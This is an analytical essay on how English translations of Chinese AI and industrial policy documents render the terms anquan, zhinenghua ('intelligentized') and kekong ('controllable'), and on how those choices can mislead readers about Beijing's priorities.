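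*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a July 2026 speech in Shanghai in which Xi similarly called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American group that wants governments to coordinate on AI, collected these statements to show that China is willing to do so. The collection is therefore little guide to how often Chinese leaders talk about other priorities.

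Even shikong ("loss of control") is used in more than one sense. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a research center at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term for AI. It proposes that the term mean either that the system fails to pursue the goals humans intended or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. But it also quotes Framework 2.0 on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which refers to the fear that terrorists will get this knowledge from an AI system. An analyst who only counted the phrase would therefore confuse humans losing control of AI with humans misusing it.

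The newer texts make it hard to argue that anquan in Chinese AI policy is only about censorship, but they don't refute Colville's point about priorities. TC260 discusses loss of control at length in its frameworks, but when it turned its 2024 document into a draft national standard, it dropped the passage on AI that deceives humans or copies itself and kept the political content rules. Framework 3.0 still uses anquan very broadly. The Chinese text includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips among what the official English calls "inherent safety risks of AI".

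### How a translation loses its footnote

Many readers encounter CSET's choice of "safety" for the generative AI standard through other publications. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has a footnote on CSET's title that doesn't give CSET's reason for choosing the word, but the report describes what the standard tests for, including bias, privacy violations and political control. That description is more useful than either title to a foreign safety institute looking for a Chinese partner.

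AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, has a copy of CSET's translation of the February 2024 version. It includes a warning that "translators' notes and other metadata may be omitted" and a link to the original. The note on anquan is missing from the title and the opening section, where a reader would need it. Part of another note, on the legal status of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, appears in the middle of a sentence about AI that might deceive humans. A machine-generated summary above the text also uses "safety" without explanation.

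CSET is responsible for choosing "safety" in the standard and for the note missing from AGORA, which is its own project. It is not responsible for the wording of the pledge or of TC260's frameworks, because Chinese organizations wrote the English. Colville criticizes analysts who see "AI safety" and assume a shared concern. Printing CSET's footnote in full would help those analysts, but it would not show what 17 companies meant in a different document.

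None of these writers measured how much the English word affects readers. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same translated standard, with "safety" in one version and "security" in the other, and asking both groups what the Chinese government is worried about.

The official English is no more stable than CSET's. All four of these Chinese titles use anquan for what the text is meant to ensure:

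| Document | Official English for anquan |
|---|---|
| Companies' pledge, 2024 | "Safety" |
| Generative AI standard, 2025 | "security" |
| Successor to the pledge, 2025 | "Security and Safety" |
| TC260's Framework 3.0, 2026 | "Safety" |

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) succeeded the pledge. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Chinese word behind "Security and Safety" is the same one used in the pledge, though an English reader might take the new title for a turn toward security. The sixth commitment did change, replacing a mention of "uncontrollable elements" with a promise to prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. The network's own name also differs between the languages, with "Safety" before "Development" in English and after it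 in Chinese.

Other writers' translations also vary. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) uses "security" where TC260's own English title uses "Safety". The page begins with "ChatGPT said", so the word probably came from a chatbot.

Labels also change outside China. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, for example, and Elmgren and colleagues observe that such institutes "increasingly go by other names".

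## "Intelligentized" and "controllable"

CSET's translation of the proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan lists three principles for Chinese industry: "intelligentization (智能化), going green (绿色化), and integration". The first two Chinese terms end in the suffix hua (化), which is similar to the English "-ize" or "-ization". The translator put the second term into everyday English but translated the suffix literally in the first, producing a word few English speakers use.

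Zhineng (智能) means "intelligence" or "intelligent" and is the second half of the Chinese for "artificial intelligence". Zhinenghua means making something intelligent, usually by adding AI, sensors or automation. CSET chose to translate the suffix hua (化) as "-ization" in "intelligentization". It translates other words with the same suffix differently, such as shengtaihua (生态化) as "ecosystem-driven" and shizhanhua (实战化) as "combat readiness-oriented".

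### The third stage of military modernization

Chinese military writers use zhinenghua for the last of three stages, after jixiehua (机械化, "mechanization") and xinxihua (信息化, "informatization"). Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), of the American research organization CNA, explain the stages in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (PLA stands for People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces). They draw on 52 articles in Chinese military, Party and state media. Mechanized forces replace human strength with machines, so mobility, range and firepower matter most. Informatized forces connect those machines through networks and try to know more than the enemy. In the third stage, AI takes over some of the work that people used to do with information systems.

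The stages overlap. Bresnick (2024) notes in the CSET report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to reach basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. In the same speech, he asked it to speed up intelligentization.

Bresnick defines the term broadly, as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense, and calls Chinese definitions "purposefully vague". Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found no consensus, and most of the writers they read did not define the term. Translators therefore have no official definition to guide their choice of an English word.

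### Where the English word came from

The word "intelligentization" predates CSET, which opened in 2019. It appears in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), where the economy and society move "from digitization and networkization to intelligentization". Elsa Kania, one of the plan's four translators, had used "intelligentized" in testimony to a US congressional commission in February 2017.

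In later academic work on the PLA, Kania settled on "intelligentisation", with a British "s", to match the English that Chinese journals such as *China Military Science* sometimes use. Kania listed "intelligencization", "smartification" and "AI-ification" as possible alternatives and was open to debating the choice.

China's official English wording also varies. The English version of China's 2015 defense white paper uses "smart", which Kania chose not to adopt. In a 2020 statement that Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote, the Ministry of National Defense used "intelligent military systems", while CSET's 2026 translation uses "an intelligentized military system". Matching the official English is therefore a weaker reason to use "intelligentized" than it first appears, because "smart" and "intelligent" also match official wording.

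Translators had already faced this problem with xinxihua ("informatization"). The English word is rare outside writing about China, and some translators prefer "computerization" or "introducing IT". Anyone who accepts "informatized" has good reason to accept "intelligentized" too, because the matching endings show that the words belong to one series.

### "Intelligent", "smart" and "AI-enabled"

Pollpeter and Kerrigan use both forms. They translate zhinenghua zhanzheng (智能化战争) as "intelligent warfare", which tends to mean AI in fighting, and junshi zhinenghua (军事智能化) as "military intelligentization", which covers military uses of AI in general. The split also follows English grammar, since "intelligent" works well before a noun but English has no ordinary noun for the process of making something intelligent. They too write "informatized to intelligentized" when they describe war changing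 from one stage to the next.

The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College also prefers the plainer "intelligent". CMSI (2024) introduced two translations from the Chinese navy's newspaper as a guide to "intelligent warfare". Both CMSI and CSET translate Xi's phrase 无人智能作战力量 as "unmanned intelligent combat forces". CSET uses "intelligent" here because the Chinese has no hua, and it writes "intelligentized" a few lines later, where the Chinese does.

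When CSET writes "intelligentized", readers can often tell that the original Chinese has the suffix *hua*, which a translation like "intelligent warfare" hides. The benefit is small, since *hua* adds the idea of a change under way, which matters in a plan but hardly at all in a description of a drone.

"Intelligent" is also ambiguous, since "intelligent warfare" could mean warfare conducted cleverly. The noun is worse, because "intelligence" in a military text usually means information about the enemy. Bresnick reports that China's 2019 defense white paper noted the PLA's growing focus on its "intelligence" in warfare, and a reader who saw only that phrase would probably take it to mean spying.

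"AI-enabled" is the clearest of the alternatives. Bresnick uses "Intelligentized Warfare" in the report's subtitle but "AI-Enabled Warfare" in its headings. But "AI-enabled" is a little too narrow. Bresnick's own definition includes other advanced technologies, and Kania cites a Chinese article headlined with the claim that military zhinenghua is by no means only artificial intelligence.

### Factories, police and hospitals

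CSET does not reserve "intelligentized" for the armed forces. The word turns up across both of the plans that it translated:

| Field | 14th Five-Year Plan (translated 2021) | 15th plan proposal (translated 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | "intelligentized (智能化), and green manufacturing" | "digital and intelligentized transformation of manufacturing" |
| Public services and policing | "intelligentized social safety net" | "digitalized and intelligentized development of healthcare" |
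| Armed forces | "intelligentized weapons and equipment" | "intelligentized military system" |

This follows from Murphy's consistency principle and reflects Chinese usage, since Party planners use the same word for hospitals and weapons. The 2017 AI plan has its own civilian series, from digital to networked to intelligent, so the planners did not simply borrow the word from the PLA.

Many English readers first meet the word "intelligentized" in writing about the PLA. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), written by a Japanese army colonel for an American military journal, explains "intelligentization" as the PLA's concept of using weapons systems based on AI. Someone who learned the word there could easily find "intelligentized" healthcare a little sinister, although the sentences around it are about disease control, emergency care and blood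 supplies.

In the policing example, "intelligentized" is less misleading than "social safety net", because a reader puzzled by the coinage may look it up. In English, a "social safety net" normally means welfare payments. In the 14th plan, the phrase comes from a chapter on social stability, and the sections that follow deal with disputes, drugs, terrorism and cybercrime. An English reader could take an "intelligentized social safety net" for a computerized benefits system.

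"Intelligentized" has also stayed more stable than "smart" and "intelligent" because it has no handy synonym. Translators swap the two ordinary words without thinking much about it. For zhineng zhizao (智能制造), which has no hua, CSET wrote "intelligent manufacturing" in the main text of the 14th plan, "smart manufacturing" in a table in the same chapter, and "smart manufacturing" again in 2026. DigiChina's AI plan has both an "intelligent economy" and a "smart economy".

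### The official "digital and intelligent"

In several of the 2026 passages, CSET translates a newer compound, shuzhihua (数智化), which combines shuzihua (数字化, "digitalization") and zhinenghua. CSET uses "digital and intelligentized transformation" for manufacturing and "digitalization and intelligentization" for services. For the same proposal, *China advances from digitalization to intelligent digital transformation* (Liu, 2025), an English article from the *People's Daily*, uses the plainer "digital and intelligent development" for manufacturing and "digital and intelligent transformation" for services.

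The meaning is nearly the same, and the official English is easier to read. A non-specialist would immediately understand it as a push to put software and AI into factories. CSET's version is closer to the Chinese, but it omits the characters 数智化 in these passages, so readers can't see that two English words translate a single Chinese one. This matters a little because Liu presents the move from "digital" to "digital and intelligent" as a strategic shift, and an analyst trying to date that shift would need to search for the Chinese compound.

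The coinage is easiest to defend in the military series. In CSET's 2021 translation, the armed forces are to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", and the 2026 translation repeats this almost word for word. An analyst can see immediately that the goal has not changed and trace it back to Xi's 2017 speech. "Smart" or "AI-enabled" would make the link harder to spot, particularly if translators chose different words.

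But a word as odd as "intelligentized" can also make the doctrine seem more settled, or more alien, than it is. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers still arguing over how much control to give machines. Most expected people to stay in command, and a minority thought machines would eventually replace them. Bresnick, who reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles, found that many of the authors doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for military use, and American officers have similar arguments in ordinary English.

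The case for "intelligentized" is weaker in civilian passages. "AI adoption" or "smart" would often work, with the characters in brackets for anyone who wants to trace the term. CSET could translate the word differently depending on context, as it did with qiangguo, but readers might then think the PLA had a special term, even though hospitals use the same word.

A footnote would be an easier remedy, but CSET does not attach one where it introduces zhinenghua in either plan. On the page where the term first appears in the 2026 translation, a footnote lists other possible translations of "cyber powerhouse", but "intelligentization", surely the stranger expression, is accompanied only by its Chinese characters.

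### Who controls what?

Unlike "intelligentized", "controllable" looks so ordinary that few readers will stop at it. The Chinese kekong (可控) joins ke (可, "can be") to kong (控, "control"). Like the English word, it leaves out who does the controlling. In Chinese technology policy, it sometimes refers to the requirement that people be able to control an AI system, and sometimes to China's goal of controlling its own supply of a technology.

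The human-control meaning appears in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, a translation of norms that a state committee on AI governance issued in 2021. The six basic requirements include fairness, privacy, accountability and "the assurance of controllability and trustworthiness". The controllability requirement does not specify who has control, but CSET's introduction describes this subject as "human control over and responsibility for AI". The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reprinted the introduction in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

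When kekong refers to supply, it usually follows zizhu, as in zizhu kekong (自主可控), which CSET translates as "independent controllability" in both plans. The phrase applies to production chains in the 2026 translation, and to manufacturing and improved crop varieties in the 2021 translation. For crops, it clearly refers to supply rather than to keeping the plants under human control. The same sentence includes a call for research on "stranglehold" technologies for seeds, meaning technologies that foreign suppliers could use to cut off China's access.

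Zizhu is hard to translate in texts about AI because it can mean either "autonomous" or "home-grown". DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan uses "autonomous unmanned systems" for the first meaning and a "national indigenous" platform for self-driving vehicles for the second. A careless translator could turn zizhu kekong into "autonomous and controllable". Applied to AI, that sounds like a machine that acts on its own but can be shut off, when the planner may have meant a system built on Chinese chips.

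CSET's "independent" avoids that mistake, but "independent controllability" is still hard to understand without an explanation. Readers could take it to mean control over each production chain separately. "Domestic control" would be less literal but much clearer.

### "Secure and controllable"

The hardest phrase to translate is anquan kekong (安全可控), because anquan is ambiguous and there is no zizhu to suggest that the phrase is about supply chains. The 2017 AI plan uses anquan and kekong together in two different settings. The first is a passage on AI's possible effects on jobs, privacy, law and international relations. It ends with a call to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", in DigiChina's translation. Here the words clearly refer to managing AI's effects on society.

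The second comes from a paragraph on research, products and industry, where the goals are for Chinese theory to lead, for China to occupy the "technological commanding heights", and for applications to be "secure and controllable". DigiChina changed "safe" to "secure" here, which suits the competitive tone but also makes the reader more likely to think of foreign suppliers and hackers. The paragraph doesn't make clear whether the danger is a faulty application or a foreign company that can switch it off, and it could easily be both.

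The 14th Five-Year Plan uses the phrase when discussing economic security, where CSET translates the goal as achieving "security and controllability" in important industries, infrastructure and strategic resources. Shortly afterwards, the plan uses the same four characters about financial software, and CSET's translation is "the security and control of the core technology". The difference is slight, but "controllability" sounds like a property of the technology, while "control" sounds like something the state intends to take. CSET does not print the Chinese characters in either place.

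| English phrase | Where it appears | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| "controllability and trustworthiness" | AI ethical norms, 2021 | people control AI systems |
| "safe, reliable, and controllable" | AI plan, 2017 | the state manages AI's effects on society |
| "secure and controllable" | AI plan, 2017 | unclear |
| "security and controllability" | 14th Five-Year Plan | China controls key industries and resources |
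| "independent controllability" | both five-year plans | China controls its own supply |

### How a reader could mix them up

In CSET's translation, the manufacturing chapter of the 14th plan begins with a promise to "adhere to independent controllability (自主可控), safety, and efficiency". The chapter then discusses intelligent robots and "intelligentized" manufacturing. A reader who cares about AI risk could reasonably take the opening sentence as a commitment to keep smart machines safe and under human control.

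That reading would be wrong, because the rest of the chapter is about bottlenecks in components and software, more varied sources of supply, and keeping key links of production inside China. The word "safety", again a translation of anquan, makes the misreading more likely. The chapter also calls for supply chains with "greater safety and reliability", which must mean supplies that nobody can cut off. If anquan were translated as "security" in both places, fewer readers would think of accidents with robots.

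The reverse mistake is just as easy. A trade analyst who has read a lot about "independent controllability" might see "the assurance of controllability" in the ethical norms and conclude that Beijing wants companies to use Chinese-made AI. CSET's introduction would correct this, but a report that copies only the list of six requirements omits that correction.

Counting uses of "controllable" in Chinese plans could overstate concern about runaway AI, because the count will include references to seeds, supply chains and banking software. But the word sometimes refers to real commitments to human oversight, which readers will miss if they assume it always means industrial policy.

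CSET attaches no translator's note to "controllability" in the passages from the two plans, but it prints 自主可控 in brackets after the main uses of "independent controllability". A reader who doesn't know Chinese can therefore learn to recognize 自主 as a sign that the sentence is probably about dependence on foreign suppliers. CSET adds no brackets after the phrase about crop varieties or after "security and controllability", so there the reader must rely on the surrounding sentences alone.
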